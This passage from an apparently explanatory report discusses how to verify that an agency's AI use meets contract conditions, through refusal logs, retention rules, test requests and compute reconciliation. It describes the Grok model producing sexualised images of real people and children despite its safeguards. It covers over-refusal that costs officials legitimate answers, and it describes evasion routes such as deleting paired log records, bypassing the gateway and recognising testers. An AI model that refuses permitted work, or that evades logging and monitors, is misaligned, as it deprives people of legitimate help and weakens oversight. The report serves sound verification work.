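Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one and issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could supply updates. The majority did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the statute did, as Steptoe reports.

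On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

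The September decision could discourage providers from asking to read logs of military use, although neither ruling depended on who may read them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A provider that insisted on inspecting logs might fear the same treatment, even though a right to read them limits the military much less than a ban on certain uses.

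The department also has other suppliers. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). A senior official said that by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

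### Zero retention and the provider's copy

Many civilian customers do not want the provider to keep their requests either. Under a *zero-retention agreement*, the provider processes a request and returns the answer but stores neither. This protects the people named in the requests, but it also leaves a verifier without a second record to check the agency's log against.

Even ordinary retention may be too short for an audit. OpenAI's usual API terms have allowed it to keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The provider could therefore have deleted its copy of the 14 March request by 13 April, and a verifier who began work on 20 April would have only the agency's version. Retention terms differ between products and can change with a new model, so a contract that relies on the provider's copy should specify how long the provider must keep it.

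A provider could also delete the content and still keep useful evidence. The agency's gateway could send a secret random value with each request. The provider would hash the request together with that value, then discard both and store only the hash, the request number and the time, so it could no longer read or guess the request. If the agency later produced a text and the random value, the verifier could check them against the provider's hash. The zero-retention agreement would have to allow this explicitly, because the hash and time still record somebody's activity.

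### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a promise to delete content. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments.

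The order applied to most ChatGPT users and to ordinary customers of OpenAI's API. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their content. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

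The copyright dispute determined how long users' conversations were kept and who might read them, although the users had no part in it. Legal disputes could affect an agency's log in the same way. Its custodian might keep the content only to verify three usage conditions, and then have to produce it in a divorce case or a criminal investigation. Encryption does not fully prevent this, because a court can order the keyholders to decrypt.

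### Keeping less content

The most reliable way to prevent misuse of a log is to keep no content in it. Hackers can't steal deleted text, and a later government can't search it for opponents. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for the purpose. Officials may work better without a permanent record if having one would deter them from asking the model about a sensitive case. These arguments are strong in the agency's case, because its log would contain information about people who never agreed to its use of AI.

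However, a verifier that cannot read any content has almost no evidence on condition (c). The agency can reduce the risk without giving up that evidence by setting a short retention period. If the verifier inspects every three months and needs another month to choose entries, the agency must keep texts for about four months. At 100 gigabytes a month, the store would hold at most about 400 gigabytes. The agency could keep the hashes and metadata longer to show that it deleted texts on schedule and not selectively. Once the verifier opens an inquiry, the agency must stop deleting the relevant texts, because otherwise it could wait until they expire.

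During the retention period, sealed storage with split keys can keep the texts from casual readers. Using a new key each month also makes deletion easier. When the period ends, the keyholders destroy their shares of that month's key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. A dishonest holder could keep a copy of a share, but could not use it unless enough other holders had also kept theirs.

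The keyholders also need a rule for when to open an entry. One option is to read a text only for a specific reason, such as a complaint or a mismatch between the agency's log and the provider's record. This protects the privacy of most citizens, but a careful offender may give the keyholders no such reason. The official who searched for the councillor on 14 March used a listed account during working hours, and the metadata of that request looks like that of any other.

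A small random sample would give such offenders some reason for caution. If inspectors opened 300 of the 10 million texts each month, any given text would have a 1 in 33,000 chance of being read. Sampling at this rate would intrude little, but it would also do little to deter a single search. An official who made 1,000 searches in a month would have only a 3 percent chance of having any of them opened. Each opening should create a log entry with the inspector's name and the reason, so that somebody can check whether the inspectors have begun to track people themselves.

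## Recording refused requests

A refusal is evidence that a safeguard was running and that somebody made a request that it blocked. Suppose the agency's system refuses 60,000 of its 10 million requests in March, an average of about 80 an hour. If the log then shows two busy hours on 14 March with thousands of answers and no refusals, somebody probably switched the filter off, which a log containing only answers would not reveal.

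Refusals also show what people tried to do. An official might ask where the councillor has been, be refused, and get an answer only after rewording the question twice. The answered request alone could have come from the press officer. The two refusals before it make an attempt at tracking more likely, although a press officer might also reword a request that the filter had wrongly refused. As with failed starts on an ignition interlock, the parties should agree in advance whether a refused request counts against the operator.

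The agency may want this evidence too. If a citizen complains that officials used the model to find her address, the agency can show that the system declined the request.

### Four kinds of refusal

A request can fail at several points, and each leaves a different trace.

| Kind | Example at the agency | What makes the decision | What an ordinary log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access denial | An account that is not on the list tries to log in | Gateway | A failed login, often with no request text |
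| Filter block | A rule stops a question about a named person's whereabouts | Safety filter | A verdict, if the recorder covers the filter |
| Refusal in prose | The model replies that it cannot help to locate people | Model | A successful request with a short answer |
| Partial answer | The model lists the councillor's public events but withholds her home address | Model | A successful request |

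Access denials are the main evidence on condition (a), the list of permitted accounts, but they give no information about content. Filter blocks are easy to count because the filter returns a definite result. Refusals written in prose are harder to count because they pass through the gateway as text, like any other answer.

Some safeguards flag a request without refusing it. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's account of the Pentagon's AI deals, describes two layers of safeguards in the version of Claude for classified networks. The model itself could refuse a request, and separate classifiers could either block it or flag it for later analysis. A count of refusals would omit flagged requests because they are still answered.

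Filters can also act after the model has finished. X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, says its classifiers check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards, according to Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). If the second check blocks an image, the model has produced forbidden content but the user never receives it. One company might record this as a refusal and another as a generated image.

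The operator usually decides which events count as refusals, and it has an interest in the total. A verifier should therefore set the rule before anyone opens the log, as Zhao proposes for compliance rules in general. For example, a reply could count as a refusal if it gives none of the requested information, with partial answers in a separate category.

Applying such a rule to millions of replies requires software, and small error rates matter at that scale. If a classifier wrongly labelled 0.5 percent of 9.93 million ordinary answers as refusals, it would add about 50,000 false refusals to the 60,000 real ones. People should therefore read a sample of the replies and use it to correct the estimated number of refusals.

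### A proposed format for refusal records

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a common format for refusal records. Each record is sent as a signed statement under RFC 9943 to a transparency service, which returns a receipt. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which carries no IETF endorsement. Version 04 is dated 24 October 2026 and expires in April 2027.

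The format has four types of record:

- *ATTEMPT*: the system received a request.
- *DENY*: the system refused it.
- *GENERATE*: the system produced the content.
- *ERROR*: the system failed for a technical reason, without making a policy decision.

The system must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. It then adds exactly one of the other three entries, which includes the identifier of that ATTEMPT. If the system wrote only a single entry at the end, it could leave out any request whose outcome looked bad, and nothing would show the omission. With the ATTEMPT already in the log, a missing outcome is visible. Version 03 stated that this order "prevents" selective logging, but Version 04 claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts.

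The format requires little beyond this link. An ATTEMPT must contain an identifier, a time, the name of the system, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. The model, the policy version and the user's hashed identity are optional, although the agency's verifier would need at least the policy version and the user's hashed identity.

The draft leaves each deployment to decide what a system should refuse and how to classify requests. It defines a refusal as an AI system's decision to decline a generation request, which leaves some harder cases unsettled. If the gateway turns an account away, the account may never submit a request to the AI system, so the log may contain no ATTEMPT. A partial answer has to count as either a DENY or a GENERATE, because each attempt can have only one outcome. The format allows extra fields, so the agency could add one for partial answers, but other users of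 the format might not recognise it.

The draft also covers only content, so it leaves out refused actions, such as when the tool software blocks an email because nobody approved it. A companion draft, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), covers refused agent actions, and its signed summaries can go to the same kind of transparency service.

### Balancing attempts against outcomes

Because every attempt should have exactly one outcome, the totals should satisfy

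ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR.

Kamimura calls this the *completeness invariant*. Suppose the agency's log for March contains 10,000,000 attempts, 9,930,000 generated answers, 60,000 denials and 9,600 errors. The outcomes add up to 9,999,600, so the agency has to explain 400 attempts with no recorded outcome.

Some of the 400 attempts without a recorded outcome may have been in progress when the month ended. At four requests a second and ten seconds each, around 40 are open at any moment. A crash would leave about that many without outcomes, so it would take about ten crashes to account for all 400. Other attempts may be waiting for a person to review them. The verifier should list the attempts and check when they occurred. A cluster around a known outage is reassuring, but 400 attempts from one account, scattered over the month, would suggest that somebody withheld the outcomes.

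The difference of 400 is a net figure, so the verifier also has to match the records one by one. If 100 attempts had two outcomes each and 500 had none, the totals would be the same. An outcome with no matching attempt means that the system either logged an outcome that never happened or failed to log the request.

Even a log that passes both checks can contain wrong labels. The agency could record inconvenient refusals as errors, or the system could answer a forbidden question and write a DENY, and the log would still balance. A refusal record establishes only that the system logged a refusal at a certain time.

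### Deleting a request together with its outcome

Suppose the 400 turn out to be answers whose records a faulty server had delayed. The corrected log balances:

10,000,000 = 60,000 + 9,930,400 + 9,600.

An administrator now removes the search for the councillor on 14 March, along with its GENERATE record. The attempts and the answers both fall by one:

9,999,999 = 60,000 + 9,930,399 + 9,600.

The equation still holds. It would also hold if the administrator removed a thousand such pairs, or a thousand refused requests with their denials.

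Kamimura acknowledges this weakness and points to the transparency service's log as the remedy. The complete log has 20,000,000 records, two per request, and the altered one has 19,999,998, so a checkpoint that fixes the number of records exposes the deletion. But the pair must have reached the service before the administrator deleted it. Under the draft's suggestions, a basic deployment may register its records once a day. At the agency's average rate, that would leave up to about 320,000 requests and their outcomes open to removal at any given time.

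Stricter deployments would register records within minutes or seconds. The agency could also wait for the receipt for each ATTEMPT before passing the request to the filter. It would then have to commit to the request before knowing whether the outcome would be embarrassing. The draft does not require this. Under the draft, the system must create the ATTEMPT before the safety check, but registering the ATTEMPT is only a "should".

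None of this helps with a request that never produced an ATTEMPT. Kamimura states that the format cannot detect a system that bypasses logging, and that trusted hardware or attestation would not by themselves prove that every request entered the log. The format also does not protect against collusion between the system that issues the records and the service that stores them. The service does not check the equation, so someone else has to check it.

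The proposal has also hardly been used. Version 04 lists no known external implementation. Kamimura's own organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against this format. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted an *evidence pack*, a bundle of records and receipts that a company would hand over for inspection. The agency could adopt the format, but it would be among the first to test whether an authority accepts an evidence pack.

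### Judging a refusal from a hash

The draft forbids storing the original prompt so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material, a serious concern for a service that receives requests for images of child abuse. The log holds only a hash of each prompt, and the stated reason for a refusal should not quote the prompt.

The drawback is that nobody can tell from the log whether a refusal was right. In the draft's example, a DENY record gives the category as non-consensual intimate imagery, a risk score of 0.94 and the reason "Content policy violation detected". The user may have asked the system to undress a stranger or to retouch a holiday photograph. Nor can anyone tell whether the system was right to answer a request, because a GENERATE record has the same form for a forbidden image as for a landscape.

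Anyone who kept the prompt, such as a user complaining about a refusal or a tester who sent the request, can still hash it and find the matching ATTEMPT and its outcome. An outsider can test guessed prompts in the same way. To guard against this, the draft suggests access controls, rate limits and short retention periods, but not hashing prompts with a secret random value.

The agency deals mostly with text that is lawful to possess, so it has the better option of putting only hashes in the refusal log and keeping the prompts in sealed storage with split keys. The draft's ban appears in the definition of the hash field, and it is unclear whether it covers a separate store. Even an encrypted archive of child abuse images could be illegal to hold, so a verifier may have to accept weaker evidence about the requests that matter most.

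### The Grok images of January 2026

Kamimura presents the Grok scandal as the reason for the draft. Version 02 is dated 30 January 2026, when the scandal was still unfolding. Grok is a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out what happened. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit images on X with Grok. People used it to undress others in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

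Outsiders could estimate how many images Grok published, but not how many requests it refused. The research group AI Forensics started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The newspaper El Universal counted 30 to 60 users a minute asking Grok to put women in bikinis, but the newspaper could not count requests in private chats, as Pulso notes. Three million images could have come from 3.1 million requests if a filter stopped about 3 percent of them, or from 30 million requests if it stopped 90 percent. The harm to the people in the images would be the same, but a company's claim to have working safeguards would be much more credible in the second case.

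X limited image generation to paying users around 9 January. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept the investigation open. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that it had still been able to make such videos and post them on X.

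The central question in the Amsterdam dispute was whether later safeguards worked. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, and nothing in the process checked whether he had consented.

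After Offlimits first mentioned its tests, the lawyers asked it for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. A good request log could have contained all five, but the companies would have needed at least the account or a time to find the entries. The companies later repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok on X refused them. The Amsterdam District Court held that this did not remove the doubt about the safeguards. A later refusal shows only how the system behaved that day, after any changes to the filter. Language and image models can also respond differently when given the same prompt again.

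The companies also said they had not tested prompts that specified a minor's age, because the law forbids such tests. The court found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not generate such images. On 26 March it prohibited the conduct, with penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the central finding was that the companies had not shown that their measures were effective.

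Refusal records might have helped both sides in this case. Offlimits could have matched its prompts to an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE record from 9 March, showing that the system let them through. The companies could have produced records of denials for similar requests, with the policy version in force. Over the scandal as a whole, though, the records would have settled less than the draft's stated rationale suggests. They could show that Grok refused some requests but, with only hashed prompts, not how many of the images it produced it should have refused to make.

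Regulators have used other methods. Ofcom explains that companies under investigation must answer its questions accurately and completely or face fines. This gives it a legal route to internal records. By October 2026 it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had complied with the law. Journalists continued to test Grok. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) mentions that Reuters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people pictured had not consented.

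In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. In *Attorney General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office accuses them of promoting the product's safety while failing to prevent the sexualized images. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and acts against accounts that try to break them, according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, a copy of an Associated Press report. Neither claim has been tested at trial, and a dated log of refused requests would be relevant to both.

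### What a falling refusal count could mean

After xAI's first restrictions, a group of US attorneys general accepted that the number of nonconsensual, sexually explicit images appeared to have fallen, but still demanded assurances that the safeguards were effective and durable (DC Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Falling refusal counts call for even more caution, because they can accompany either better or worse compliance.

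Suppose the agency's refusals drop from 60,000 in March to 45,000 in April. In March, officials made 25,000 forbidden requests, of which the system caught 80 percent, and it also refused 40,000 harmless ones. At least four changes could explain the April figure:

| Month and cause | Forbidden requests received | Forbidden requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total refused | Forbidden requests answered |
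|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 25,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| April, fewer people try | 6,250 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 1,250 |
| April, offenders switch to another model | 6,250 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 1,250, plus those the other model answers |
| April, the filter is weaker | 25,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| April, the filter makes fewer mistakes | 25,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |

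The number of forbidden requests that the agency's model answers ranges from 1,250 to 20,000, with the same refusal count each time.

Reading a sample of refused requests would identify the last case, because harmless requests would make up 56 percent of the refusals instead of 89 percent. It would not distinguish a weaker filter from fewer attempts, because the refusals look alike in both cases. To tell those two apart, the verifier has to read answered requests. In a random sample of 3,000, it would expect about six forbidden requests if the filter had weakened, and probably none or one if fewer people had tried. The verifier can't do either check if the log contains only hashes. It could measure the filter's strength more directly by sending unannounced test requests.

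The agency's log is identical whether the offenders gave up or opened a private account elsewhere to use another model, so sampling the log would not reveal a switch.

Changes in the system can also move refusals from one category to another. When X limited image generation to paying users, people without a subscription presumably met a payment page before their prompts reached any filter. The number of filter blocks could therefore have fallen even if the filter had not changed. Virginia argues that the limit did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable". A verifier should compare the four kinds of refusal separately and check each month whether the policy version or the access rules changed.

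### Rewarding refusals

If a regulator treated a high refusal count as a sign of diligence, the agency could easily inflate the count. Many filters give each request a risk score and refuse those above a threshold. If the agency lowered the threshold, the filter would refuse more harmless requests along with a few more forbidden ones. The agency could also write a script that repeatedly sends forbidden requests for the filter to block. A system that refused everything would still satisfy the draft's equation, with 10,000,000 attempts and 10,000,000 denials.

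The count of refused requests does not show the harm done by over-refusal. Officials lose answers they are entitled to, and some may turn to personal chatbot accounts that the agency does not log. The usage condition might then be less secure than before, even though the official log would suggest stricter enforcement.

Targets for other moderation figures can have a similar problem. For example, a company can meet a target for reviewing reports quickly and still reach the wrong decisions. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal material and planned to check the figures against its own tests.

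A more useful measure would combine the share of forbidden requests that the system answers with the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Moving the threshold alone cannot lower one rate without raising the other. Estimating these rates requires the text of some requests and people to judge it.

### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

According to a contract document obtained by The Intercept, the US Department of Defense wanted "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

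Whether this wording was ever binding is disputed. OpenAI says the department proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. It also found a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, that indicates that they agreed to an expanded version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the executed contract, told The Intercept hours later to disregard this, and said days later that the text was not the final version. The department says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. The version of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

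A request for fewer refusals can have an innocent purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military planner who may lawfully do this work would meet many such refusals. But Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks such a request probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI has said that it was and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work.

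Other suppliers seem to have been more flexible. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models for the department, while OpenAI initially offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails.

A model that seldom refuses could still run behind a classifier that blocks requests or flags them for review. The clause, as The Intercept reports it, concerns the models and does not mention such classifiers. If a contract did require few refusals, a low refusal count would show only that the supplier had met that requirement. To check whether the customer complied with the usage conditions, a verifier would need the flagged requests and their answers. Under the refusal-events draft, the log would record them as ordinary GENERATE events unless the operator added a field for the flag.

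## Detecting use that was never logged

All the checks described so far start from a log entry or from a place where one should be. If the official who searched for the councillor on 14 March had run that search without going through the gateway, the agency's log would still pass all of them.

A log is *complete* if it contains everything the system should have logged. Zhao proved that the log alone cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Where to look depends on how the official reached a model.

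| Unlogged use | Where a trace might remain |
|---|---|
| A second connection to the provider's model | The provider's own records |
| A copy of the model on the agency's machines | Power and network meters, and the machines themselves |
| Another supplier's model | That supplier's records and invoices |

The last case may not be a breach, because condition (c) forbids using "the model" to track people, not using a rival's model. A statute that banned such tracking with any AI system would cover this case, and whoever enforced it would need evidence about every model the agency could access.

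Some rules can be verified without a complete log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI activities, points out that rules requiring some computation are easier to verify than rules forbidding it. If the agency had to run an accuracy test every month, a reliable record of each test would be enough, even if other use went unlogged. But the agency's three conditions contain the words "only", "every" and "not", so a single unlogged request could break any of them.

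### Making the recorder the only way in

The provider can try to make the logging gateway the agency's only route to the model. It hosts the model and accepts the agency's requests only if they use a key stored in the gateway's hardware security module. Attestation gives evidence that the gateway is running the approved recorder. Requests that bypass the gateway then fail, so there is no unlogged use to detect later. Providers already issue access keys to their customers, so a basic version needs no new technology. This approach assumes that agency staff have no other key. An official with a private account at the same provider can reach the same model, and the provider may be unable to connect that account with the agency.

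The arrangement also assumes that the provider has the only copy of the model. A model consists largely of its *weights*, a file of numbers produced by training. Some developers publish this file, and anyone who downloads such an *open-weight* model can run it without contacting the developer, who then has no key to withhold. An ordinary laptop can be enough, since eight billion weights at four bits each take up 4 gigabytes.

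The same difficulty arises when the agency runs a licensed copy in its own server room. Attestation covers only the machines the verifier knows about, so it would not reveal a second machine that has loaded the same file.

Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them would narrow this gap, though it wouldn't protect weights that are already public. Baker and colleagues think this encryption might let a verifier learn of every use of a model, even on a small scale. Each chip would sign a certificate for every job it ran. Because the operator could discard certificates, the chip would also keep a count that can only go up, and sign the current total when the verifier asked. If the signed total was 500 and the operator produced 499 certificates, the verifier would know one was missing. Alternatively, the chip could restrict its functions unless the verifier regularly confirmed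 that the certificates had arrived.

Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that the work needed to keep a model's weights inside the data centre that trained it would take one to five years. The data centre would have to be secure even against insiders working for its own government. They estimate two to six years for restrictions on nearly all the world's AI chips, and think extending such control to consumer hardware is probably infeasible.

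### Seeded test requests

A *seeded test request* is an unannounced request that the verifier sends to check whether the system handles and logs it correctly. The verifier could ask a few officials to send such requests from their own accounts. It would note the text, time and answer of each, and later ask the agency for the matching log entries. If the agency cannot produce an entry, the log is incomplete.

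Suppose the recorder misses a fraction f of all requests at random. A single test then has a chance of 1 − f of reaching the log, and n independent tests all reach it with a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes missing is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 3 percent of requests go unlogged, 100 tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Smaller fractions require many more tests:

| Share of requests unlogged | Unlogged requests a month at the agency | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance |
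|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 300,000 | 99 |
| 1 percent | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.001 percent | 100 | About 300,000 |

Like the keyholder's monthly samples, these tests are likely to miss rare omissions. The verifier would need about 30 million tests, three times the agency's own monthly traffic, to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that the recorder drops one request in 10 million. If all 100 tests appear in the log, the verifier can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 3 percent of requests go unlogged, which could still be nearly 300,000 a month.

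Someone who omits entries on purpose will not choose them at random. If an administrator altered the recorder to drop questions about people's whereabouts, tests about tax forms would all still appear in the log. The verifier can therefore concentrate its tests on the kind of request that someone might want to hide. If the agency's staff asked 2,000 questions about people's whereabouts in March and 200 went unlogged, that would be 0.002 percent of all traffic but 10 percent of this kind. The verifier would then need only 29 tests of this kind for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing from the log.

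The tests must also look like ordinary requests. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or network addresses and behave well only for them, although they think this may be difficult. Realistic tests are especially hard to design for condition (c), because a question about an invented councillor is easy to recognise as a test, and answering one about a real councillor would violate the condition. The verifier could use volunteers who agree to be the subject of a search, and the contract should explicitly permit such tests.

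This method needs no special hardware, so a verifier could start as soon as it had permission and realistic test requests. But the verifier can test only the routes it knows about. If the gateway logs every request it receives and the hidden requests go elsewhere, f is zero on the tested route. The formula then gives zero, and even 10,000 tests would all pass.

### Reconciling the log with chips, power and traffic

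An unlogged request still uses a chip, electricity and usually a network connection. *Reconciliation* compares the work recorded in the log with a measurement that whoever keeps the log does not control, so it can sometimes reveal a route that the verifier didn't know about.

Suppose the agency runs the model on its own machines, and a request and its answer together average 800 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes. The 10 million logged requests then come to 8 billion tokens. If the machines could have processed 12 billion that month, the gap is 4 billion tokens, enough for 5 million more requests. The machines may have been idle some of the time, since few officials work at night, or they may have processed requests that were never logged. The token count alone isn't enough to tell idle time from hidden use.

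A power meter can help. If the machines draw 10 kilowatts at full load and 3 when idle, the logged work would take 480 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, and the total consumption should be

480 × 10 + 240 × 3 = 5,520 kilowatt-hours.

Machines at full load all month would use 7,200 kilowatt-hours, so a reading close to that would need an explanation. A reading close to 5,520 supports the claim that they were idle, but only within the estimate's error. A 5 percent error, or 276 kilowatt-hours, is enough to run the machines at full load for another 39 hours and answer about 820,000 requests.

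Real estimates may be much less precise, because power and chip time do not translate neatly into work done. The share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves, its *utilisation*, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the job and the hardware, according to Baker and colleagues. They outline three ways to cope with this. The simplest works out how much chip time the declared work should have taken:

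chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The verifier has to estimate utilisation, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If it assumes 40 percent and an honest operator achieves only 30, a quarter of the operator's chip-hours remain unexplained. If the operator achieves 50 percent, it can use a fifth of the hours it accounts for to do other work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high but realistic utilisation, to limit hidden use, and help honest operators reach it.

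The verifier could also calculate the number of operations from the power draw, but this is difficult because a chip's efficiency varies with its temperature, its clock speed and the type of calculation. Another option is to check whether the pattern of power or data flow over time matches what the declared work should produce. It is unclear how easily somebody could produce the expected pattern with less work and use the time saved for something else.

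Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that the chip's designer, manufacturer and owner may all be colluding against the verifier. A national regulator may not need to be so suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who trusts the performance counters built into the chips does not need external power sensors. The agency's regulator might therefore read those counters, provided that the agency's administrators cannot alter the readings.

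The verifier can also compare the log with network traffic. At roughly 4 bytes a token, 8 billion tokens are about 32 gigabytes of text. Formatting and encryption add to this, but the verifier would have reason to ask why if a *network tap*, a device that copies passing data, measured several times the expected volume. The agency's firewall could also record connections to other AI suppliers, even when encryption hides the content. It would not record requests that officials sent from their own phones over a mobile network.

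Taps inside a data centre would reveal more but are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues explain that the links between individual chips carry around a terabyte a second and often use proprietary designs, so tapping them would require modifying the hardware. The links between servers are more accessible, but they carry 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds from a single tap. The tap could keep only a random sample instead, but nobody has yet worked out how to establish from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

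A tap could keep the traffic it copies hidden from the verifier by sending only a hash of each block, while the operator stores the data. The verifier would later select some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed computer and show which logged request explains it. Data that no logged request explains would point to hidden use. This works only if every connection is tapped and the verifier knows about every cluster.

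### Re-running logged requests

Reconciliation is reliable only if the log entries are accurate. If the agency logged answers as coming from a large model but produced them with a smaller one, the log would account for more computing than those answers used. The agency could then use the difference to serve unlogged requests, and the totals would still match. Invented entries would have the same effect.

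To detect false entries, the verifier can rerun a random sample of logged requests on the model named in the log and compare the answers. The formula for test requests also gives the chance of catching a false entry this way. Rerunning confirms that the logged model gave the logged answer, but it cannot find requests that were never logged.

An honest entry may also fail to match because most chatbots choose each token partly at random. To prevent this, the operator can record the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random choices, and the verifier can reuse it. Even with the same seed, rounding can cause a mismatch. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small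 numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server may change this order from one run to the next. *Vosti* (2026), which presents a system for reproducible answers, describes how a busy server groups a request with different requests each time, splits its prompt into pieces of different sizes, and discards and recomputes intermediate results when memory runs short. These choices can alter the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. The changes are usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one. The rest of the answer can then diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

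Engineers can remove this variation or allow for it. *Vosti* removes it by requiring scores to be identical to the last bit whenever the model, configuration, prompt and random state are the same. Its developers report speeds comparable to ordinary systems on jobs that mainly generate text. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens as usual, then checks them in a separate step and rolls back if it finds a mismatch.

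Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the result, and re-running entire groups of requests when one request can affect another. Hardware errors would remain, but the studies they cite found at most about thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Baker and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to replicate a model's answers exactly.

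The other approach, in *DiFR* (2025), tolerates small numerical differences. It repeats the computation with the same random numbers, and the paper reports that this reveals even subtle errors in how a provider has configured a model. The paper does not evaluate the approach with *speculative decoding*, which speeds up generation by having a fast method draft several tokens that the main model checks together. It proposes a procedure for one version of speculative decoding, but each of the many variants would need its own changes.

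Re-running a request requires its full text, so it conflicts with zero-retention agreements and with logs that contain only hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by having the verifier choose a random sample from a list of hashes, so that the operator has to keep only the texts that match the sampled hashes. The agency should commit to its answers before it learns which requests the verifier has chosen, so that it can't take more care with those. A secured computer could then re-run the chosen requests and report only whether the answers matched.

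### How far the international proposals reach

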